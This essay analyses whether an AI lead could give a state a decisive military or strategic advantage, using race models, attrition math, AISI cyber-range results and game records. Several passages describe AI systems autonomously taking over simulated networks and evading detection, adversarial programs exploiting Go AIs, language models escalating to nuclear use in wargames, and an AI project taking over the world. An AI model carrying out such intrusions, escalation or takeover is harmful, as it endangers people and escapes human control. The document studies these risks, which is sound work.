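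The fourth world, "Subversion", requires a capability gap. With a lead of 0.3, the frontrunner wins 95% of the time if both pause. If the laggard races, the frontrunner's chance falls to 82%, but it still prefers to pause. The laggard can raise its chance from 5% to 18% by racing, and it will race unless C is above about 3.9.

Doubling σ to 0.2 makes restraint much easier. For two level states, the value of C at which a mutual pause becomes stable falls from about 1.6 to 0.8, and the value at which both pause regardless falls from 8.9 to 2.2. The laggard in the previous example now joins the pause at a C of only about 1.9. Restraint is easier because cutting corners adds less to a state's chance of winning when luck matters more. Racing against a rival that pauses now raises that chance from 50% to only 68%. Reducing the winner's advantage, W, also makes restraint easier. With σ back at 0.1,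 lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds for level states to about 0.8 and 5.9.

In the formula used by Roussel and his co-authors, one of the two states always wins, even if both pause, so a higher σ only shifts some of the frontrunner's chance of winning to the laggard. They interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but that doesn't quite fit, because such doubt would lower both states' chances. The result is better read as showing that a less predictable race gives states less reason to cut corners.

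The 15% risk is also an assumption. The authors base it on surveys, including one of over 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as permanent loss of control. Those answers are about AI in general, not the risk a state would add by racing instead of pausing. The model uses the same 0.15 to set how much speed a state gains by racing, so a more dangerous race is automatically a faster one. The model includes only two states, which choose once, and the contest ends when one of them builds superintelligence. The authors expect that adding more states would leave less room for a pause.

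### A race without luck

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which luck plays no part in who finishes first. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster.

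If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and the size of its lead determines how careful it can be. Suppose the teams are so hostile that each regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.3, because the second team could only catch up by abandoning safety altogether and making disaster certain. The leader's win then carries a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.9, the risk would fall to 10%.

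In this model, knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two such hostile teams with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a risk of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks that it wouldn't have without that knowledge. For less hostile teams, sharing information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

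In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel and his co-authors allow it to be worse, and they attribute their Trust and Subversion worlds to this change and to limiting states to a choice between racing and pausing.

### AI on both sides of a cyberattack

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, applies a version of Tullock's formula to computer network break-ins in which attacker and defender both use AI. Suppose an attack without AI succeeds 20% of the time. If AI doubles the attack's strength, the chance rises to 33%. If the defender's AI then makes the defence four times as strong, the chance falls to 11%. But the attacker can also use AI to find ways around that defence. If this halves what the defender's AI added, the chance rises to 17%. Bono calls the defence's loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. As the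 defender deploys more AI, the attacker has more reason to invest, because there is more defence to wear down.

Under Bono's conditions, each side's investment eventually settles at the same level, wherever the two sides start. A defender who adopts AI late suffers more breaches before then but isn't permanently behind. A head start in AI spending therefore brings only temporary gains in this model. A lasting advantage has to come from something else, such as cheaper or more effective AI.

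Bono gives most weight to whether warnings from one part of a network help protect the rest. For example, in a network with ten entry points and a security team with a fixed amount of attention, each entry point gets a tenth of the benefit of the defender's AI if warnings aren't shared, and all of it if they are fully shared. Bono concludes that full sharing "completely neutralized" the attacker's advantage from having more places to attack.

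That claim compares what an extra unit of defence achieves with what an extra unit of attack achieves. A larger network may still be less safe than a small one. In the example above, before the attacker finds ways around the defence, full sharing keeps the chance of a breach at each of the ten entry points to 11%. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the attacker still gets in somewhere 69% of the time, compared with 96% without sharing.

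### Measuring decisiveness

None of these models includes an estimate of how decisive an AI lead would be in practice. Roussel and his co-authors chose their values of σ as illustrations, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that luck plays no part in the race, and Bono didn't fit the cyber model to data. Nobody appears to have estimated r or σ for a contest between states whose main difference was AI.

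Estimating r, which sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning, would require many comparable contests with known results and a measure of each side's strength that doesn't depend on those results. At a 2 to 1 lead, the stronger side wins 67% of the time if r is 1 and 80% of the time if r is 2. Distinguishing between these values by the usual statistical standards would take about 90 such contests.

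Researchers have some data on how a lead affects the odds in conventional battles. Hirshleifer cites T. N. Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which equal numbers didn't quite mean equal odds. Dupuy attributed this to German units fighting more effectively. An estimate for AI would similarly have to adjust for how well each side used its systems, which can't be determined from computing power alone.

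Cyber exercises would be the easiest place to start, because researchers can repeat them with stronger and weaker AI on each side. They would give an r for breaking into networks, which might be very different from the r for winning a war. Data from wars may also leave out the most lopsided contests, which would best show what a large lead can do, because states that expect to lose often give in without fighting.

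## When do small advantages add up to near certainty?

Most contests consist of smaller encounters, and the way these combine to decide the outcome can make the same advantage decisive or nearly worthless. Suppose better AI lets a state win 55% of its encounters with a rival. If a single encounter settles the war, the state has a 55% chance of winning it. If the war goes to whoever wins most of 101 encounters, that chance rises to 84%. The state would almost certainly succeed if it needed to win only one of the 101, and almost certainly fail if it had to win them all.

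### Many rounds favour the better side

Over 100 rounds, a side with a 55% chance of winning each round finishes 10 wins ahead on average, but luck typically moves that margin by about 10 in either direction. Over 10,000 rounds, it finishes 1,000 wins ahead on average, and luck typically moves the margin by only about 100. The average margin grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the effect of luck grows with the square root of that number.

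| Chance of winning each round | Best of 11 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | almost 100% |

These figures assume that the rounds are independent and that the advantage lasts. A rival that keeps losing has a strong incentive to copy what works. If it catches up after 21 rounds, so that the remaining 80 are even, the better side's chance of winning a best-of-101 series falls from 84% to 58%.

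Many conflicts have no fixed number of rounds and go on until one side runs out of forces or money. Mathematicians call the simplest version gambler's ruin. Two gamblers start with n coins each and bet one coin per round until one of them is broke. If the better gambler wins each round with probability p, the chance that he ends up with all the coins is

p^n / (p^n + (1 − p)^n)

A gambler with a 55% chance of winning each round wins the whole game about 88% of the time if both players start with 10 coins, and 99.996% of the time if they start with 50. These odds follow Tullock's formula, where the two strengths are the players' chances of winning a round, p and 1 − p, and the decisiveness parameter, r, is the number of coins each player starts with. So two analysts who disagree about r may actually disagree about how far behind a state can fall before it collapses.

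The better gambler's own reserves matter far more than his opponent's. With 10 coins, he has an 87% chance of never going broke, even against someone with an unlimited supply, but with one coin his chance is only 18%. A state with superior AI but few weapons could similarly lose everything to early bad luck before its advantage added up.

The weaker gambler should try to shorten the game. If each gambler has 10 coins and the weaker one stakes all of his on the first round, he wins 45% of the time instead of 12%. A state that expects to lose a long war of attrition has a similar reason to gamble on one early battle.

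### When one success is enough

An intruder who wants to steal a weapon design has to get into the network only once. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models carry out such break-ins on simulated networks it calls ranges. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

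AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10.

If each try has an independent 30% chance of success, ten tries will all fail with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%, so at least one will succeed about 97% of the time. At 60% per try, three tries are enough for a 94% chance of at least one success. Trying again is also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full run at roughly $85 for two earlier Anthropic models, so ten runs would cost less than $1,000.

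The 97% figure is uncertain, partly because ten runs are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true success rate were 7%, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be only about 50%.

A bigger problem is that real attempts are seldom independent. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route for the attacker to find. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI said that Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up.

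Suppose an attacker is equally likely to have a model like Sol or one like GPT-6 Astra, and doesn't know which. The first run has about a 50% chance of success. With ten independent runs at 50% each, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. But this attacker's runs all use the same model, so they would nearly all work or nearly all fail, and the chance of at least one success in ten would still be only about 50%.

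Defenders also react to failed tries. The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools, and it did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms. Models also began with access to the network. Suppose that on a real network each try has a 30% chance of success, and each failure has a 50% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out permanently. Even with unlimited tries, the attacker would succeed only 46% of the time.

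Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that avoiding detection is a different skill that has improved much less. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51%.

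Defenders can use the same models to search for weaknesses first. In a two-week exercise on a test copy of its own research platform, AISI found a previously unknown misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Once defenders fix a flaw like that, attackers can't succeed by trying the same route more times.

### When every step must work

An attacker's plan is less likely to succeed the more steps it requires. If a plan has 100 independent steps that must all work, and each is 99% reliable, the plan succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If each step is 99.9% reliable, it succeeds about 90% of the time. For the plan to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to be about 99.99% reliable.

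Small improvements in reliability can have large effects. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, finishing 30% of runs would imply a 96.3% chance of completing each step, and finishing 60% would imply a 98.4% chance. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would therefore double the number of complete takeovers.

But the steps weren't equally hard. The later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The figures for Mythos Preview fit this. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, so its seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18. They would have averaged about 12 if all the steps had been equally hard. A single hard step can stop a model that is reliable on the others.

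A plan is much more likely to succeed if the attacker can notice a failed step and repeat it. Three independent tries raise a step's chance of success from 90% to 99.9%. Without retries, a plan with 100 steps at 90% each would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. With up to three tries at each step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. AI that detects and corrects mistakes quickly might help more than AI that makes slightly fewer of them. Retries don't help when the first failure gives the plan away or lets the enemy retaliate.

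Lasting political control also requires repeated success. Suppose a dominant state has five rivals, and each has a 1% chance every year of breaking free and rebuilding its forces. The chance that none does so in 50 years is 0.99^250, or about 8%. If the dominant state could reverse 95% of these escapes, its chance of keeping control for all 50 years would rise to 88%. But the yearly risk might fall as control became more secure, or rise as the technology spread, so the model is a poor guide to how long any real regime would last.

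### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it common-cause failure when one hidden error makes many apparently separate efforts fail together. Suppose a plan to disable an air-defence network assumes that the enemy's radars can't detect a new drone, and there is a 10% chance that this is wrong. If it is wrong, the radars can detect every drone, so the attacker's chance of success can't rise above 90% however many it sends.

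The same limit applies to the best-of-101 series. A side that wins 60% of rounds has a 98% chance of winning the series. If there is a 10% chance that it has misjudged the contest and really wins only 40% of rounds, its overall chance falls to 88%. Playing 1,001 rounds raises this to 90%, but more rounds can't raise it further, because a side that wins only 40% of rounds is almost certain to lose a long series.

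AI may make shared errors more common. A thousand copies of one model have the same training and may have the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between a thousand people who worked separately. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, got as far as step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked a particular skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. Either way, most additional copies would probably have stalled at the same step.

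One shared error can also make many attempts succeed together. A mistake in the Zero Energy router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Because all 23 successes came on a network with this flaw, they are weaker evidence about well-configured networks than 23 successes on separately built networks would be.

When every effort has to work, success can be more likely if failures share a cause than if they are independent. Suppose an attacker launches 100 missiles, each with a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all 100 work only 37% of the time. If the only possible fault is a bug that affects either every missile or none, all 100 work 99% of the time and none work the other 1%. A planner who assumes independence in the second case will underestimate both the chance that every missile works and the chance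 that none do.

Repeated failures at least give some warning. Suppose a hacker believes there is a 90% chance that his method is sound, with each try having a 30% chance of success, and a 10% chance that it is useless. After ten failures in a row, he should put the chance that it is useless at about 80%. But a state that discovers its mistake during a surprise attack may have no chance to correct it.

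### Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of combat in which small advantages grow as the fighting goes on. Suppose R red units face G green units. Each red unit destroys green units at a constant rate a, and each green unit destroys red units at a constant rate b. Then

dR/dt = −bG and dG/dt = −aR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aR² − bG² stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts positive, Red wins, because it would have to be negative for Red to reach zero first. This is the square law, which says that an army's fighting strength equals its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because each extra unit adds to its own side's fire and gives the enemy one more target to destroy.

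In an example from *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005), Red has twice as many units as Green, but each Green unit is three times as effective. Red wins with half its units left. Green's units would have to be four times as effective to match Red. In the same model, AI that doubled the effectiveness of every unit would help only as much as having about 41% more units.

This model makes victory look certain because it leaves out luck. If 101 units fight 100 equally good ones to the end, the larger force always wins and has 14 units left. In a real battle between such evenly matched forces, a few lucky shots could decide the result.

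*On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (Kearney and Martin, 2019) adds chance to Lanchester's model. Units die one at a time, and the chance that the next loss falls on a given side is the enemy's share of the total firepower. When 12 units fight 10 equally effective ones, the first loss falls on the smaller side 55% of the time. Each loss weakens the side that suffers it, and the larger side wins 77% of battles.

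By Kearney and Martin's approximate formula, 120 units beat 100 about 99% of the time, although the ratio is the same. With 101 against 100, the larger side wins only 55% of the time. The square law, which treats the outcome as certain, is therefore a good approximation when the armies are large and the gap between them is wide, for much the same reason that a long series favours the better player. Kearney and Martin's version treats each loss as an independent random event, so it leaves out shared errors, such as a plan that leads the whole army into an ambush.

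The weaker side may also be able to change how the battle works. In MacKay's example, Green wins with nearly 60% of its units left if it can split Red in half and fight the halves one after the other. Better intelligence and faster coordination could help a smaller force do this.

The square law also assumes that every unit can find a target and fire at it. MacKay considers a small, technologically superior force that has plenty of targets, while its enemies can't make full use of their numbers. Suppose 100 green units, each 50 times as effective as a red one, face 1,000 red units. By the square law, Red wins with about 700 units left. By MacKay's alternative formula, Red is down to about 80 units by the time Green has lost half its force, and Green can then win even if the square law applies for the rest of the battle. A technological lead is worth much more in this kind of battle than under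 the square law, so an analyst who applies the wrong law could predict the wrong winner.

Neither version predicts real battles well. MacKay reports poor fits to data from Kursk and the Ardennes. The equations that fit best vary so much from battle to battle that he thinks they are of little use for forecasting a particular one. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) also finds that simulations of historical battles diverge from the documented outcomes, and attributes this to chance events. Lanchester's laws are more useful for showing which conditions make a lead grow than for calculating a probability of victory.

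### Strategic tasks by structure

The percentages below assume independent rounds, tries or steps. Many real operations combine these structures. A disarming strike, for example, has to destroy every weapon, but the attacker may be able to fire at each one several times.

| Strategic task | What success requires | Illustrative odds | What could change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning one decisive battle | One win from one try | 55% stays at 55% | The battle breaks down into many smaller fights |
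| Winning a long series of drone or air engagements | Most of the rounds | 55% per round gives 84% over 101 rounds | The rival copies or counters the advantage |
| Winning a war of attrition | Outlasting the rival | 55% per round gives 88% with 10 units a side, and over 99.9% with 50 | The rival stakes everything on an early battle |
| Stealing one weapon design | One success from many tries | 30% per try gives 97% over ten tries | A failed try alerts the defenders, or every try has the same flaw |
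| Keeping every intruder out | Stopping every attack | 99% per attack gives 37% over 100 attacks | A second line of defence catches intruders who get through the first |
| Disarming a nuclear-armed rival | Destroying every weapon that could retaliate | 99% per weapon gives 37% over 100 weapons | The attacker can strike again before the rival responds |
| Keeping lasting control over all rivals | Stopping or reversing every escape | 99% per rival per year gives 8% for five rivals over 50 years | The dominant state can reverse most escapes |

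## What do games between machines and people show?

The odds in that table are invented, because nobody can replay a war a hundred times to see how often the stronger side wins. Games are played many times and scored, so we can measure both the gap in skill and how often the stronger player wins.

Chess federations rate players with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

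E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, 400 points gives 91%, and 800 points gives 99%. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so the score gets closer to 100% without reaching it.

This is Hirshleifer's difference formula with ratings in place of forces. The 400 is a convention that sets the size of a point, but the formula also implies that rating leads add up, which players can test. If Ann scores 76% against Bob, and Bob scores 76% against Carol, Ann should score 91% against Carol. This works well enough among human chess players for federations to rely on it.

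An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the chance of winning. A player who scores 76% over 100 games may have won 76 and lost 24, or won 52, drawn 48 and lost none. That difference would matter a great deal to a government that feared defeat.

### Chess without a queen

Chess and Go programs passed the best humans some time ago and now win almost every game against people without a handicap. Lichess's *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that Tang, a grandmaster, scored only 4 of 44 points against an early version of Leela, an open-source chess program. Leela took 91% of the points, which is the share the Elo formula predicts for a 400-point rating lead. Later versions are much stronger.

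Chess games in which both sides start with equal pieces provide little evidence about a state with better AI but a smaller army. Odds games are a closer comparison, because the program starts without some of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an unofficial match in which Leela started without a knight and beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses.

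In November 2025, the chess engine Leela played 31 games against people in Jerusalem, starting each game without one of its rooks. Its opponents ranged from good amateurs to an international master, the title below grandmaster. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Every human who won played with at least 97% accuracy by Lichess's measure, and some players lost despite accuracy above 90%.

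The project estimates that, at this slow pace, Leela without a rook would be an even match for a player rated about 2400, and Leela without a knight would be an even match for a strong grandmaster, rated about 2600. If the rook estimate is right, a player rated 2800 would score about 91% against Leela without a rook, and a player rated 2000 would score about 9%.

Even very strong human players do worse against a chess engine when they have less time. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly at three minutes each plus two seconds a move, the engine Leela started without a rook and won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. The Leela project estimates that the difference between blitz and slow chess is worth about 600 Elo points in these games, enough to turn an expected score of 3% into an even match.

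The newest results come from a blitz challenge in early 2026, in which Leela gave up its queen in return for only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that it scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, nearly all of them international masters. After the organiser allowed an extra second per move, Leela's performance fell by more than 100 points. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, eventually beat it 20–14 and was the only player to come out ahead.

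The project published all these odds results itself, the players chose whether to take part, and the blitz prize was only $300. Still, the results show fairly clearly that superior skill can make up for a lot of missing material, especially when the opponent has little time to think. A state with better AI and fewer weapons would therefore want to force its rival into quick decisions, and the rival would want to slow the contest down.

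Skill can make up for only so much missing material. A chess program left with only its king can't checkmate anyone, however well it plays. Leela also has complete information about where every piece is and what it can do, which no general has in a war.

### How small a winning edge can be

Poker adds hidden cards and a lot of luck. In January 2017, Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. Each side began every hand with $20,000 in chips, and the larger of the two compulsory bets was $100. The chips weren't real money, but the professionals shared $200,000 in prizes according to their results. Libratus finished ahead by about $1.77 million in chips, or less than $15 a hand.

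Brown and Sandholm calculated that a player only as skilled as its opponents would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing as well as Libratus by luck. That figure implies that luck typically moved the result of a hand by about $1,400, nearly a hundred times Libratus's edge. With that much luck in each hand, Libratus would have been ahead only about 54% of the time after 100 hands, 63% after 1,000 and about 85% after 10,000.

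The poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands in 2019 against five professionals at a time, with a $100 compulsory bet. It won an average of about $5 a hand after a statistical correction that removed much of the luck, but the standard error was still about half that amount.

Libratus's small edge was enough to win because the match was played over so many hands of poker, but starting a war is more like betting everything on one hand.

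### Stratego

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's identity stays hidden from the opponent until it fights. The pieces can start in more than 10^33 arrangements, whereas a hold'em player has only 1,326 possible hands. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, which reached the top three on an online Stratego platform, but this result didn't settle whether machines had overtaken the best humans.

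*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom some consider the best player ever, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and the program did not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

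In theory, randomising protects a weaker player. A perfect mixed strategy would have earned Niemeijer half the points on average if he played equally often from each side, but he got 15%. Nobody can work out that strategy by hand in a game this complicated. The protection is more useful to a state that only has to choose evenly among ten equally good hiding places than to one that has to plan a whole campaign.

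Some programs that outplay the best humans still lose to them often. In Generals.io, two players expand across a map that they can only partly see. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report that their program came first in all ten weekly rankings while it was on the public ladder. It still lost more than a quarter of its games against each of the two strongest humans.

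| Game | AI's record | AI's score | Elo lead that predicts this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, early Leela against Tang | 37 wins, 6 draws, 1 loss | 91% | 400 |
| Stratego, against Niemeijer | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss | 85% | 300 |
| Blitz chess without a rook, against top-50 grandmasters | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | 75% | 195 |
| Generals.io, against the two strongest humans | 189–67 and 32–18 | 74% and 64% | 180 and 100 |

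Systems called "superhuman" can therefore win anywhere from just under two-thirds of their games to nearly all of them. Sokota and his co-authors note that strong Stratego play requires a lot of randomising, so competent players beat top players more often than they do in chess. War, like Stratego, involves hidden information, which is a reason to expect upsets there too.

A program can't prepare for a whole war the way it can for these games, because nobody can accurately simulate, for example, how a government will react to losing a fleet. Ataraxos learned Stratego by playing against itself in a simulator that followed the rules exactly and ran millions of moves a second. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to help with other problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators. Parts of war, such as air combat or missile defence, may qualify.

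### How weak players beat the best Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games. The new program didn't play Go well, but it led KataGo into unusual positions, typically involving a ring of stones, where KataGo made mistakes that a person would easily avoid. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

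*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that novices can easily learn to defend against an attacking program that beats KataGo, even though KataGo beats every ordinary human opponent. Elo ratings can't describe this, because they place all players on a single scale, on which a program that beats KataGo would be expected to beat anyone KataGo beats.

Researchers also tested three ways to repair the weakness. One was to train KataGo on positions it had misjudged, which its developer had already begun to do. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker. But after further training that used 8% as much computing power as the repair, the attacker began winning again, taking up to 92% of games. KataGo was harder to beat when it searched more deeply before each move, but one attacker still won 56% of games against a 2024 version set to search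 very deeply.

Another repair alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final version usually beat every earlier attacker, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing power won 81% of games against it. Tseng and his co-authors also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and it lost to the same sort of attack.

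These results help a state that is behind in AI only if it can find a similar weakness in its rival's systems. The Go attackers learned by playing huge numbers of games against a copy of their target. A state could rarely practise against a copy of its rival's system unless it stole the system or the rival had built it on a model that anyone could download. Even if the state found a flaw, a person supervising the system might notice a mistake as obvious as the ones in Go and step in if there was time.

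### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Some simulations look much more like international politics. *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study (Payne, February 2026), describes 21 games in which language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of the three models played six games, and each model played itself once.

On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. An action at the nuclear level also had a small chance of accidentally escalating further. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

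| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | With a deadline | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 (67%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 (33%) |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule turned two lesser nuclear attacks or threats by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

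The 95% figure is a percentage of games, not decisions, and games averaged about 31 decisions each. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on what a state should do in 76 separate escalation scenarios. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, but no model recommended using them in more than 1.9% of its answers. If each decision carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of 31-decision games would include it.

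The two studies used mostly different models, but the rules probably explain much of the remaining gap. In Payne's games, a player could win by escalating further than the opponent. Jensen and his co-authors only asked for a recommendation, which had no consequences. Their models were also inconsistent. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

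AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders would never let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. It adds that models have no data on fighting a nuclear war to learn from, and that data from one conventional war is a poor guide to the next. Payne proposes using language models to study crises, not to make nuclear decisions. He says this will work only if researchers first check where the models reason like people and where they don't.

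The win rates are weak evidence that one model was better than another. A player with an even chance in each game would win at least 8 out of 12 about 19% of the time. The difference between games with and without deadlines is more striking. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not fully explain the change. Even so, a single rating for each model would have predicted the winners poorly.

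In one of those games, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness, but GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A chess player that far ahead would almost always win, because the opponent can't bring in new weapons. A state losing a war can escalate if it has the means, so a lead in the fighting may not decide the outcome.

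## Can a small lead in AI grow into an overwhelming one?

A state with better AI might be able to extend its lead, since AI systems can help to design their own successors. Most people who expect AI to be decisive rely on this possibility. They think that if one state is a few months ahead when AI takes over most AI research, it could end up too far ahead for any rival to catch up.

### Why a fixed lag could matter more

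Suppose two countries follow the same path of progress, with one L months behind the other. If capability doubles every T months, the leader's capability is 2^(L/T) times the follower's.

| Follower's lag | Capability doubles every year | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 128 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 4,096 times |

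A lead of the same length in time becomes a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. A seven-month lead is a 3.4-fold gap if capability doubles every four months and a 128-fold gap if it doubles every month. If military strength rose in proportion to AI capability, the leader's chance of winning would rise from 77% to 99% under Tullock's formula with r = 1, in which each side's chance equals its share of the two sides' combined strength.

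AI capability has no natural unit, and strength may not rise in proportion to it. Researchers might measure capability by the length of the tasks an AI system can finish, but a system that finished tasks 128 times as long wouldn't make an army 128 times as strong. The table also assumes that the follower stays the same number of months behind while progress speeds up, which is far from obvious.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

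In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one AI project could gain a decisive advantage even if progress were gradual. He assumed that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that at several points in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give as much advantage as a 30-year lead did then. Technology projects often have leads of about that length. He estimated at least a 30% chance that some AI project would become able to take over the world.

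Kokotajlo's historical comparison probably overstates what a lead is worth, because a modern force sent back 30 years would soon run short of parts and ammunition that nobody in the earlier period could make. He also described the 30-year advantage, which he considered decisive, as a lead of at least 400 Elo points. A 400-point lead gives a state about a 90% chance of winning, so it would still lose about one time in ten.

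Critics told Kokotajlo that no single AI project could gain an overwhelming lead without producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model in which projects discover ideas and either publish them or keep them secret. Everyone can use the published ideas, so the project that keeps the most ideas secret has the most to work with. It therefore discovers new ones fastest, and its lead over each rival grows. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but Kokotajlo thought that ideas leak far more from a whole economy than from an AI project. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

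He later decided the argument was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project is 10 ideas ahead of its rival, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year. The project is one year ahead. If public research then speeds up and gives everyone 100 ideas a year, the same 10 ideas amount to a lead of about five weeks.

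Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. In his analogy, public research is a strong wind behind both cars. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

Kokotajlo agreed with a reader that the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas. In that case, a speed-up that everyone shares leaves the leader about as far from domination as before, because it still has the same 10 extra ideas. The 128-fold gap in the table applies only to a leader that makes most of its progress privately. Kokotajlo guessed that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably have enough to dominate. He also reported that Christiano,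 who doubts that a company could get so far ahead, found it plausible that a major power could.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

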